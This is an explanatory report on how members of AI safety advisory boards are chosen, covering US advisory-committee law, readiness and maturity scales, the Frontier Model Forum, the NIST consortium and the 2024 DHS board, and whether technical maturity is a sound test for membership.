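# How members of AI safety advisory boards are chosen, and whether technical maturity is a good test

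## What these boards do and how people come to sit on them

An AI safety advisory board is a group that a government or company appoints to advise it on the risks of artificial intelligence, including how to test a model before release, which uses to restrict, and what to do when a product harms someone. Since 2019, national governments, the European Union, the United Nations and AI developers such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have set up such boards, along with a few bodies that have stronger powers. Their names vary (council, panel, committee, trust), and an outsider can learn little from them. Most appointing bodies give some explanation of why they chose their members.

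Technical maturity is one possible basis for choosing members. The term covers how far a candidate's technology has come in development and real use, how established and repeatable the processes of the candidate's organisation are, and how much engineering experience the candidate has. Engineers and auditors have scales for rating technologies and organisations, but appointing bodies rarely name "technical maturity" in their published criteria. The criteria they do publish are looser, and make sense only alongside the board's powers and how its members joined.

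### Advice and decision

An advisory board gives advice that the appointing body is free to reject. An oversight body can also make decisions, such as whether a model goes on sale or who sits on a company's board of directors. OpenAI has both. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced an advisory board of researchers in psychology, child development and human-computer interaction, and added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that a committee of the company's board of directors would have authority to delay a model release until safety concerns were addressed.

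The advisory council soon ran into the limits of its power. In January 2026 its members unanimously opposed a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI had already told them that it meant to go ahead. In early March it postponed the launch indefinitely, citing other product priorities, internal concerns and technical problems. Outsiders cannot tell how much the council's opposition influenced that decision.

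A body can also move from one category to the other. OpenAI's release committee began by making recommendations, and gained the power to delay launches only after a 90-day review. US law makes much the same distinction. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) governs most panels of outsiders that advise the federal executive. Committees under the Act only give advice, and federal officials make the final decision (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*). The Act does not cover committees whose work is mainly operational, such as making or carrying out government policy.

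### Routes to a seat

The simplest way to choose members is for a minister, an agency head or a chief executive to invite them. OpenAI built its well-being council this way. It consulted many of the experts informally during 2025, then widened its search when it made the group official. The regulation that implements FACA, reproduced in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), likewise leaves it to agency heads to "appoint or invite" members, who serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them unless a statute or directive provides otherwise. Invitation is quick and gets the appointing body the people it wants, but it also gives advisers who hope to stay a reason to keep their criticism mild.

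States can nominate members instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel of representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Under this system, governments choose the advisers, rather than the person being advised, and each government has its own idea of who counts as an expert.

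An open call is a public invitation to apply for a seat, with criteria published in advance. The United States has a weaker version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023), some federal agencies ask for nominations through a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, although FACA does not require them to. Members of Congress, professional societies, former committee members and the general public may nominate people. The agency head normally makes the final choice, so a notice widens the pool of candidates but does not oblige anyone to choose from it on stated grounds.

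Existing members can also choose new ones. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram, has a membership committee that proposes new members. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over part of the company's board of directors, announced its own new member, the jurist Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, in January 2026. Anthropic (2026) cited his experience in law, governance and international affairs as the reason for the appointment.

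### Speaking for oneself or for someone else

Board members sit either as representatives, who speak for an organisation or an interest group, or in a personal capacity, as individuals who are supposed to speak for no employer or government. Two people with identical careers can sit on the same board in different roles. A member's role determines how the board treats a conflict of interest, which is a tie such as pay, shares or funding that could bias the member's advice or reasonably appear to.

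In American federal practice, a personal-capacity member normally becomes a "special government employee", someone who works for the government no more than 130 days in a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, these members must exercise their own best judgement, file financial disclosure statements and negotiate a remedy for any conflict of interest. Representatives are not government employees. Officials expect them to bring the bias of their industry, union or campaign group, and agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest.

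This is reasonable, since nobody needs to uncover the leanings of a member who is there to voice them. But it means that the shareholdings of an AI company's head must be reviewed if an agency seats that person as an individual expert, and are not reviewed if it seats them as an industry representative. Where the founding document doesn't specify the type of member, agency officials decide, using factors such as whether the member is paid. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, argued in its 2004 report *Federal Advisory Committees* that committees need to be free of conflicts of interest and to be seen to be free of them. Readers can't judge whether a committee meets either standard from a membership list that gives only names and employers.

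In international bodies, the distinction between representatives and technical advisers is even less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls its panel members "representatives" but limits them to technical feedback, and it does not commit them or itself to any policy.

### Four kinds of reason

The reasons that appointing bodies give for their choices fall into four kinds: individual expertise, the standing of the member's organisation, independence, and representation.

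Individual expertise is the most familiar basis for choosing members. It may be expertise in building AI systems or domain expertise, which is knowledge of a field where AI is used or does harm, such as medicine, power grids, civil rights or biosecurity. OpenAI chose the members of its well-being council for their knowledge of mental health and child development, little of which is engineering.

Some board members, chief executives in particular, are chosen mostly for their employer's standing. Several heads of large AI companies sat on the US Department of Homeland Security's AI board of 2024. The practical argument for including them is that they can draw on their companies' experience of how AI systems fail in large-scale use, and can act on the board's conclusions. They also bring their companies' interests to the board's discussions.

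Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five "financially disinterested" members, meaning people with no financial stake in the company's success. This kind of independence can be hard to combine with expertise, because many of the people who best understand the most advanced systems work for the developers or hold their shares.

Representation means that countries, affected groups or schools of opinion have a member on the board. A board's actual membership can fall short of this aim. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of the committees that US states have set up on AI, found that industry appears to have played the most central part in most of them, followed by government and academia. New Jersey's committee wrote that the state "should prioritize underserved communities", but cited contributors from state government, universities and the private sector as evidence of its own breadth.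 Many of the committees also had trouble defining AI. More engineers might help with that, but defining AI for the purposes of a law is partly a legal problem.

Technical maturity relates only to expertise and standing. A candidate's engineering experience is a form of expertise, and the readiness of a technology or the maturity of an organisation is a form of standing. High scores on all three would not show whether the candidate is independent or whose views the board is missing.

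### An early design study

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) took up the then open question of how a company should weigh the options when designing such a board. They define an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, which includes both advisory boards and oversight bodies. They split the design into separate choices, listed the options for each and reasoned about which would do more to reduce harm to society. They drew on the experience of a handful of boards, chiefly at Meta, Microsoft, Google and the police-equipment maker Axon. They did not measure whether any arrangement made a company safer, and they warn that general recommendations are hard to give.

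Schuett and colleagues distinguish between appointing a board's founding members and appointing later ones. A company's directors can choose the founders, as Axon's did, or a special formation committee can, as at Meta. Schuett and colleagues lean towards the committee, because a bad first choice can make the whole board fail and whoever chooses needs time and expertise. They had in mind Google's 2019 council, which the company closed a week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members. They prefer that the board make later appointments itself, since a company that keeps filling vacancies can gradually steer the board. They do not discuss the risk that a board choosing its own successors will keep picking people like its founders.

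They report that most boards have 10 to 20 members, though their list runs from 7, on the British half of an Axon council, to 22 at Meta. A larger board can take on more cases, study them in more detail and include a wider range of people. Members of a smaller board can talk and agree more easily, but one member's conflict of interest matters more. Qualified people are also scarce, which limits how large a board can reasonably be. As a rule of thumb, they suggest basing a board's size on its workload.

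The paper recommends considering candidates' expertise, diversity, seniority and public perception. It says most boards need ethical and legal knowledge as well as technical knowledge. It argues that diversity of gender, race and region makes a board more likely to spot risks that nobody has met before. Management listens more readily to senior members, which matters most on a board that can only advise. But senior people are harder to recruit, and junior people often do the actual work. Famous members can bring the company publicity, while very controversial ones may put other candidates off.

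None of the external boards examined in the paper seemed to require full-time work, and Axon's held two official meetings a year. More hours would help members understand a case, or the company, properly, but few qualified people can give up their other work, and a full-time board needs salaries. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, while members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure sums. Direct payment gives the company leverage over the board, so the paper favours indirect funding, such as a trust that the company pays into several years ahead.

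Members leave when their term ends, when they resign or when someone removes them. At Meta, a term lasts three years and can be renewed twice. Resignation can be a form of protest, as when nine of the eleven members of Axon's board left together in 2022. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never because of a decision the member had made. Federal advisers in the United States have no such protection, since the authority that appoints them can remove them at will.

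Later work has extended this design more than it has tested it. The 2023 paper identified only one ethics board able to bind its company, Meta's. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of that board's members, urges AI developers to copy its main features. It recommends a body that controls its own membership and has funding the company cannot withdraw. Members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause. These membership rules go further than those in the 2023 paper, chiefly because staggered terms stop a company from replacing many members at once. As evidence, the 2026 paper cites more than 200 binding decisions, and more than 300 recommendations of which Meta adopted about three quarters in whole or in part. These figures are the board's own and concern social media posts. They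 give some reason to think that an independent board can get a company to act, but they do not isolate the effect of how the members were chosen.

### The American rule on balance

Companies may accept or reject such advice. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires each federal committee to have a "fairly balanced" membership, judged by the members' points of view and by the work the committee has to do. Another clause protects the committee's independent judgement from undue influence by special interests or the appointing authority.

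The rule applies to the committee as a whole, so a member may hold strong views provided that the others do not all share them. It sets no quotas. The right balance also depends on the committee's task, so a panel on AI in hospitals would need different people from a panel on AI in power grids. However, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that the rule plainly binds committees that Congress creates, but binds those of the executive branch only "to the extent they are applicable", and the Act never defines that extent. Courts have generally either treated the rule as one they cannot enforce or deferred heavily to the agency.

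Regulation fills part of the gap. For many years, an agency setting up a committee at its own discretion had to submit a "membership balance plan" describing how it would find candidates and which viewpoints it sought. The General Services Administration, which oversees federal committees, rewrote the regulation in December 2025. *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) gives the purpose as streamlining and removing what no statute requires. Under the current text in the eCFR, an agency must publish a written case for the committee, including its selection criteria, in the Federal Register. It "should" also consider which groups the committee's advice might affect, and "should conduct broad outreach". None of this creates a right that anyone can enforce against the government.

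As political priorities shifted, the General Services Administration dropped all references to diversity, equity and inclusion from *GSA Federal Advisory Committee Management Program*, its internal order on its own committees. An agency order cannot remove the duty to balance points of view, which is part of the statute.

The rule also does not apply to company boards, groups that advise state officials, or meetings, such as roundtables, where outsiders give only individual advice. Congress can exempt a federal committee from it.

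The regulation covers technical knowledge only briefly. Committees that need it "should include persons with demonstrated professional or personal qualifications and experience" relevant to their tasks. Because the standard is only to "include" such people, an agency that filled every seat with engineers would still have to explain why other points of view were missing. Personal experience counts as well as professional experience, so a hospital panel could meet the standard with either a nurse who has worked with a diagnostic system or the person who built it.

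## Technical readiness and organisational maturity as conditions of membership

Anyone choosing board members by technical maturity could borrow an existing scale. The best-known one for technologies comes from NASA. According to the agency's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version, which had seven levels, in 1974. NASA adopted nine levels in the 1990s, and companies and other agencies, such as the US Air Force, have adapted the scale with few changes.

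### NASA's nine levels

A technology readiness level shows how far a technology has progressed from scientific finding to routine use. A project moves up a level by producing specific evidence. The table condenses the definitions in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

| Level | What the technology has reached | Evidence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have reported the basic principles | A peer-reviewed paper |
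| 2 | Someone has proposed a practical use, which is still speculative | A written account of the use, its feasibility and its benefit |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments suggest that the critical function works | Results that confirm predictions of the key parameters |
| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of the environment the technology must work in |
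| 5 | Components work in a simulated operating environment | Test results that agree with predictions, and a statement of what scaling up requires |
| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype works in a realistic environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 7 | A prototype works in the actual operating environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 8 | The finished product passes its tests | Test results that verify predictions |
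| 9 | The product has worked on a real mission | Documented results of the mission |

NASA illustrates both ends of the scale with the fuel cell, which generates electricity by combining hydrogen and oxygen. When someone has just learned of the reaction and suggests building a machine around it, the technology is at level 1. The fuel cells that powered the space shuttle were at level 9. At level 5, a fuel cell would be a working model tested in simulated flight conditions, and its output would have to match the engineers' calculations.

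If an engineer proposes a major improvement to the shuttle's fuel cell, the improvement starts at readiness level 1 while the existing design stays at level 9. The level describes the design rather than the engineer, who can work on both versions on the same day. It also depends on where the product will be used. NASA defines level 8 by the product's "intended operational environment", so success in an aircraft does not count as proof for orbit.

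### Readiness levels for machine learning

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, adapted the scale to software that learns from data. They considered NASA's procedure excessive for most such software, but thought developers too often rushed from a promising model to a product. Their version starts at level 0, a theoretical idea. Levels 1 to 4 take a model from small experiments to a demonstration on real data. At level 5 the researchers hand it over to product developers, who write product-quality code (level 6), connect it to existing systems (level 7) and test it in its final form (level 8). At level 9 the system is in use and continuously monitored.

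A system has the readiness level of its least ready part, so a polished hospital application built around an experimental model is still experimental. Anyone who changes a component of a deployed system has to move the system back to level 7 or lower.

Although the scale measures technical readiness, engineers are not the only people who judge whether a product should be released. The reviewers change as a project moves up the levels. At level 0 the head of the research team reviews the work alone. Fellow researchers review it at level 1, and engineers join them at level 3. Product managers and others outside the research group often first see the project at level 4, and Lavin and colleagues want every organisation to discuss possible harm and discrimination by then. At level 8 the review panel should represent everyone with a stake in the system.

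One of the paper's level 4 examples is a system that sorts microscope images of brain tissue to help a doctor find cancer. It identified the five main types of brain cancer with more than 97% accuracy. According to its developers' notes, the system assumed that hospital images would come from the same sensor as the training images, and a change of sensor meant retraining the whole model. It also needed a human expert to work with it, and nobody had validated it for other diseases. Domain experts influenced how the team measured success, because the usual balance between false positives and false negatives did not suit some rare cases.

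The scale is harder to apply to a general-purpose model because level 8 requires a demonstration "under expected conditions", and the developer cannot list all the model's uses in advance. A chatbot that has reached level 9 for drafting emails may be far below it for medical advice, and a single number would hide the difference.

### The maturity of organisations

Maturity models rate the organisation that does the work. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the US Department of Defense, began developing one in November 1986 after a request for a way to assess the federal government's software contractors. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) names the model's five levels initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimizing.

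A later version, known as CMMI, renamed two of them. IEEE's *Capability maturity model*, from the engineers' professional association, describes its levels as follows:

- **Level 1, initial.** Work is unpredictable, and projects succeed through individual heroics.
- **Level 2, managed** (formerly repeatable). Each project keeps track of its requirements, schedule and commitments.
- **Level 3, defined.** The organisation has standard processes, which each team adapts to its own project.
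- **Level 4, quantitatively managed** (formerly managed). The organisation measures its key processes statistically and sets baselines and tolerances for them.
- **Level 5, optimizing.** It uses those measurements to improve its processes and prevent defects.

The levels are relevant to AI safety. Paulk and colleagues observe that immature organisations often cut back reviews and testing when a project falls behind schedule. A developer at level 3 would have a standard procedure for testing a model before release, and would keep using it after the person who wrote it had left.

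Trained teams carry out two types of appraisal. In one, software professionals examine an organisation's processes to help it improve. In the other, a team judges whether a contractor is qualified for a piece of work, which is much closer to a test for membership. The institute also published a questionnaire as a simple tool for finding weak spots, but Paulk and colleagues complain that people too often mistook it for the model itself. A board would make the same mistake if it sent candidates a maturity questionnaire and just added up their answers.

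More recent models apply the idea to AI. The Responsible AI Institute, which assesses how organisations manage AI, uses a model with five stages: aware, active, operational, systemic and transformative. The institute drew on research into hundreds of earlier maturity models in fields such as risk management, diversity and software. Its model therefore covers a broader subject than the 1993 model, but it still rates organisations.

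### From a score to a seat

None of these scales rates a person. Suppose a government wants an adviser on AI in hospitals. It could find a diagnostic system at readiness level 9, confirm that the company that makes it has mature processes, and invite one of the company's employees. The readiness level covers one design in one setting, so it doesn't show what the employee knows about other systems, or even whether they helped to build this one. The maturity level is even less informative about the employee, because Paulk and colleagues treat reliance on particular individuals as a weakness that mature processes are meant to correct. A board is made up of particular individuals, so a CV is a better guide to a candidate's own engineering experience than either score.

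The scores also leave out much of what a safety board needs. A technology moves up NASA's scale by performing as its engineers predicted, so an unforeseen harm may not affect its level. A company can reach a high maturity level by following a consistent, well-measured process for releasing products, even if it tolerates too much harm. The ethics reviews that Lavin and colleagues propose are more relevant, but they assess the project rather than a prospective adviser. An adviser may have to weigh limited evidence, criticise an employer in front of officials, or recognise how a faulty system would hurt patients, and no readiness or maturity score measures the ability to do any of these.

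### The Frontier Model Forum

Two bodies, the Frontier Model Forum and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, do admit members by technical capability, but their members are organisations and neither body is an advisory board. The Forum is a non-profit association of AI developers that works out safety practices, funds research and helps members share information about threats. The Consortium brings organisations together to do research with a federal agency. Neither mentions a readiness level or a maturity rating in its published conditions. Both use looser tests of capability, which differ greatly in who can pass them.

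Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications*, which also lists its news, shows no new member from then until September 2026, leaving six members.

Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets three conditions for joining. First, a firm must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier AI models or deploy them at scale. Second, it must have a track record of safety. It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also give evidence that it assesses safety throughout a model's life, that these assessments "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", and that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties.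 Third, members must take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

Eligibility for the Frontier Model Forum depends largely on how "frontier" is defined. When the founders announced the Forum, they meant models that would exceed the capabilities of existing ones, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* later gave a wider definition for membership, covering any general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, judged by ordinary benchmarks or by tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer can therefore be some months behind the leader and still qualify, but the standard rises each year as new models are released. A university department, an independent testing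 group or a hospital cannot realistically meet it, however much it knows about how AI systems fail.

Anyone can verify part of the safety condition by looking for a firm's published guidelines. For the rest, the Frontier Model Forum asks for evidence but does not say who examines it or how much is enough. The requirement that a safety review "may" delay a model is also modest, since a firm could meet it without ever having delayed one. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum said that both had been required to show a "demonstrated track record" of building safety measures into development. It did not describe what they showed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test was rigorous.

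The Forum also shows how a firm's technical capability can differ from that of the person who represents it. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six members of its operating board, one from each member firm. Four have job titles in policy or public affairs, such as head of global affairs or head of national security policy. Their titles do not show what they previously studied or built, and policy staff are a sensible choice for an association that deals with governments. But the firms were admitted because they could build or run advanced models, and that test did not restrict whom they could send.

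Under a newer plan, outside auditors could check some of what companies now declare about themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the three companies intend to set up the authority by early 2027. Their model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for certifying outside auditors. An auditor's report would be stronger evidence of a safety record than a company's own account. But the audited companies would have created the body that decides who may audit them, and its enforcement powers are still unsettled.

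### The US AI Safety Institute Consortium

The consortium had much lower entry requirements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurements and technical standards, invited organisations to join in November 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) required a letter of interest to state, besides contact details, the organisation's role, the expertise it would bring, and the products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use.

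NIST defined expertise broadly. Its list of 17 areas included system design, safety, red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), fairness, economic analysis and psychometrics (the science of psychological measurement). Members could also contribute models, data, infrastructure or meeting space. NIST said it would select from complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, and its published rules did not rank applicants by skill. Those selected had to sign a cooperative research agreement with the agency.

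NIST had received more than 600 letters by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). When the consortium launched in February, NIST counted more than 200 members, including companies, universities, civil society groups and state and local governments. The first published list (NIST, 2024) included Apple, Anthropic, Bank of America and, as a provisional member, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. The Frontier Model Forum also joined, and membership eventually passed 280. The consortium required only some relevant expertise, so it could admit a union institute that could never have met the Forum's own conditions for membership.

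The government then changed what it wanted from members. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that by April 2025 NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute, which housed the consortium, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) describes the new centre as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

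The consortium went quiet until May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and reopened it to applicants. Existing members could stay if they signed an amendment accepting the changes. Its work now centres on measurement, innovation and adoption, although one of its six task groups deals with chemical and biological security. The deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, said that NIST was inviting "technically capable organizations". The phrase comes close to naming technical maturity as a criterion, but NIST set no threshold for it.

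In practice the application has hardly changed. As of October 2026, NIST asks for the same three statements as in 2023 and estimates that the form takes about five minutes. But the list of expertise has shrunk from 17 areas to 11, and "super intelligence" has replaced "AI" throughout. The list no longer includes safety, red teaming, fairness or the study of how people work with AI, and the only addition is security vulnerabilities. An organisation that specialises in how AI systems treat different groups of people would have been an obvious recruit in 2023. With the same skills, it would now be a less obvious one, because it would have to present its work under another heading, such as governance or testing methods.

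NIST says in its *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026) that it will screen and verify every applicant under its internal procedures before offering an agreement. It does not publish those procedures, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cover an applicant's technical claims, its safety practices or only its legal identity. The published requirements do not oblige an applicant to show that it handles AI safely. Individuals cannot join, which excludes researchers who have no organisation behind them.

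It is also hard to tell how well this way of choosing members has worked. NIST has not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST does discourage treating membership as a mark of quality. Members may publicly describe their role only in wording that NIST supplies, which states that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service used.

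## The US homeland security board of 2024

In April 2024, two months after NIST launched its consortium of organisations, the US Department of Homeland Security announced a board of 22 people to advise it on AI. The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board included the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, alongside civil rights leaders and public officials. It lasted a little over ten months. Its selection is fairly well documented, because the department published the legal basis and the list of members, and the Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, explained many of his choices to reporters.

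### The president's order

The board originated in President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which required the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an advisory committee including "AI experts from the private sector, academia, and government, as appropriate". The committee was to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, meaning the services that a country cannot easily do without. The department counts 16 such sectors, including energy, transport, farming and financial services.

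The order defines 33 terms, but "AI expert" is not one of them. A machine-learning researcher would clearly qualify, and so might the head of an airline that uses AI to schedule its crews. The words "as appropriate" gave the Secretary further discretion. The order reserved no seats for civil society or trade unions, even though its opening principles direct agencies to consider the views of both. Mayorkas appointed civil rights leaders anyway, but no union leader.

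### The founding notice

The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) appeared in the Federal Register on 29 April, three days after Mayorkas announced the members, so nobody could have applied under its criteria. The notice also expressly did not invite applications.

It allowed for up to 35 members besides the Secretary, who would chair the board without a vote. They would serve two-year terms, renewable twice, at the Secretary's pleasure. The board was to be "diverse with regard to professional and technical expertise", which required a range of skills across the group but set no minimum level of technical skill for individual members.

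Every seat was for a representative member, and the notice barred special government employees, whose finances the department would have had to review. Federal criminal law generally forbids government employees, including special ones, to take part in matters that affect their own finances. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, which lets the Secretary create advisory committees, makes special government employees on exempted committees eligible for a waiver. To grant one, the appointing official must review the member's financial disclosures and certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. Mayorkas could have put Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, through that procedure, but didn't have to because Huang sat as a representative.

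The label suited some members better than others. Satya Nadella plainly represented Microsoft. It is harder to say whom Fei-Fei Li represented. She is a computer scientist who co-directs an AI institute at Stanford University, and a university institute has no agreed position on the safety of power grids. She would more naturally have served as an individual.

The department also exempted the board from FACA, citing the "sensitive nature of the subject matter". The exemption lifted the Act's requirement to balance points of view and several of its transparency requirements. As Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain, a committee under the Act must announce its meetings, open them to the public, let people inspect its records and file a charter with Congress. Senators worried in 1972 that, without public scrutiny, advisers could sway officials against the public interest.

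Some topics, such as how to black out a city, should not be discussed in public. But the Act already allows agencies to close meetings for specific reasons, so the department could have closed the sensitive sessions and opened the rest. With a full exemption, it did not have to give the public minutes or advance notice of meetings.

The legal duty of balance did not apply to the board, but the department promised in the notice that its Office of Partnership and Engagement would ensure a "balanced membership" that included a cross-section of people with an interest in the department's work. The department would therefore judge the balance of a board that its own head had picked. The exemption's one condition was that the Secretary publish the board's purpose and membership in the Federal Register. The notice gives the board's maximum size and the type of member, but not the names, which the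 department published in a press release.

### Who got the seats

SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) reproduces that release. The 22 members divide as follows.

| Sector | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Chuck Robbins (Cisco), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Lisa Su (AMD) |
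| Other companies | 3 | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
| Government | 3 | Bruce Harrell (mayor of Seattle), Wes Moore (governor of Maryland), Arati Prabhakar (White House science office) |
| Civil rights, policy and research organisations | 6 | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |

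Companies held 13 of the 22 seats, and 10 of those belonged to technology companies. Li is the only member listed with a university, so academia, which the order had specifically mentioned, had one seat.

The board also had few members from the infrastructure it was supposed to protect. The department expected it to help the operators of power grids, pipelines, transport services and internet services. Delta, Occidental and Northrop Grumman brought experience of aviation, oil and defence, but none of the 13 companies was an electricity or water utility, a bank or a hospital. Bastian's statement on joining shows what infrastructure operators could add. Delta already used AI to assign crews and predict turbulence, so he could speak as a customer who depends on the technology. Few of the technology executives could do so in the same way.

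Each of the 22 members led a company, a state, a White House office or a research centre. No member's stated job was to keep a control room running or to look for faults in a model before release. People who do those jobs might know more than their chief executives about how a system fails, but a chief executive can order a whole company to change its practice. Mayorkas later relied on that authority.

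### The Secretary's reasons

Mayorkas was personally involved in choosing the members. According to McKay's *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders*, he emphasised their expertise and their understanding of what it means to put AI into critical infrastructure. He wanted practical solutions rather than theory, and told reporters that it was "very important to bring key developers" onto the board (Shepardson, 2024, *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*, Reuters).

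Mayorkas came closest to a test of technical maturity with the term "key developers." It describes OpenAI and Anthropic, and arguably the chip designers whose products the models run on, but not Delta or Occidental, which make more sense as users. He did not justify either group's selection by any measure of how well its systems worked or how carefully it tested them.

He gave a separate reason for choosing the two elected officials, Moore and Harrell. SecurityWeek's *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board* reported his remark that they were "already ahead of the curve" in thinking about AI's uses and risks. That is hard to check because it isn't tied to a particular law or programme. Harrell had a more concrete qualification, since he chaired the technology committee of the United States Conference of Mayors and could carry advice to other cities.

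Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies, including Meta and X. He told a reporter that he did not feel their work was "really within the center of what we are focused upon". Social media is technically outside the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, as FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure* notes, so the omission has some basis in the board's task.

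The reason looks weaker given the companies he did include. Alphabet owns YouTube and Microsoft owns LinkedIn, so running a large social platform did not disqualify a company. Perhaps he meant companies whose main business is social media, which would exclude Meta but not Alphabet. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Adobe, which do not run airlines or power stations, had a claim to seats because they develop AI, and Meta does too. Its Llama models were partly open, so other organisations could download and modify them. An electricity company could run one on its own computers, which made Meta as relevant to infrastructure as several of the developers on the board.

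X fits the rule better because its main business is a social network. But the rule does not explain the absence from the board of xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which was a separate company at the time.

Mayorkas also undercut the rule on the day he announced the board. When a reporter asked about AI-generated phone calls imitating Biden before the New Hampshire primary, he replied that the incident was the reason the board was needed, according to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*. He also spoke of people making small changes to videos and images to alter a message. Social networks are among the main places where such videos spread, so if manipulated media was part of the board's business, the companies that distribute it had a strong claim to at least one seat.

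### Critics and replies

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who used to work at Google, thought the companies had too much influence. "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement," she wrote in a post quoted in *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI* (Goldman, 2024). McKay warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who regulate it. The board could not regulate anyone, so the danger was less direct than the term suggests, but its advice could still shape what officials and infrastructure companies came to regard as good practice.

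According to The Stack, infrastructure companies spend heavily on technology, and several firms on the board had invested billions in selling them AI, so it was hard to imagine those firms recommending substantial limits on its use. The article also noted that the board had no academic critics of the large companies, such as Gebru or her former Google colleague Margaret Mitchell.

Mayorkas told the Wall Street Journal that he was not worried about the number of technology executives on the board. He said they understood its mission, which was not "about business development". His reply addresses the concern that they might act in bad faith, but executives can have a conflict of interest even when they are sincere. An executive can believe that wider use of AI will make power grids safer and also profit from it, and the board's founding rules gave the public no way to examine members' financial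 interests.

Goldman offers a better defence of the companies' presence, conceding that a board on AI in infrastructure needs to hear from the firms that will supply it. This is a good reason to hear from OpenAI, but it does not determine how many of the 22 seats technology companies should have had. The board could have taken evidence from companies without giving all of them seats.

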